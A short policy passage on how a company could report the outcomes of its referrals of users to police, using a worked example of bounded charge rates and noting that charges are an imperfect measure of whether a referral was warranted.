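The most serious difficulty is that a company often doesn't find out what happened after it referred someone to the police. Suppose it made 200 referrals, of which 40 led to charges, 60 were closed without charges, and 100 had outcomes it never learned. The share that led to charges could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. Even that range would be informative, especially if it moved after the company loosened its threshold for referrals. But charges are an imperfect measure, since police may stop a dangerous person without charging him and may charge someone who was only venting. The company should therefore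 also publish how often the police found a weapon or other signs of preparation, if the police are willing to share that information.
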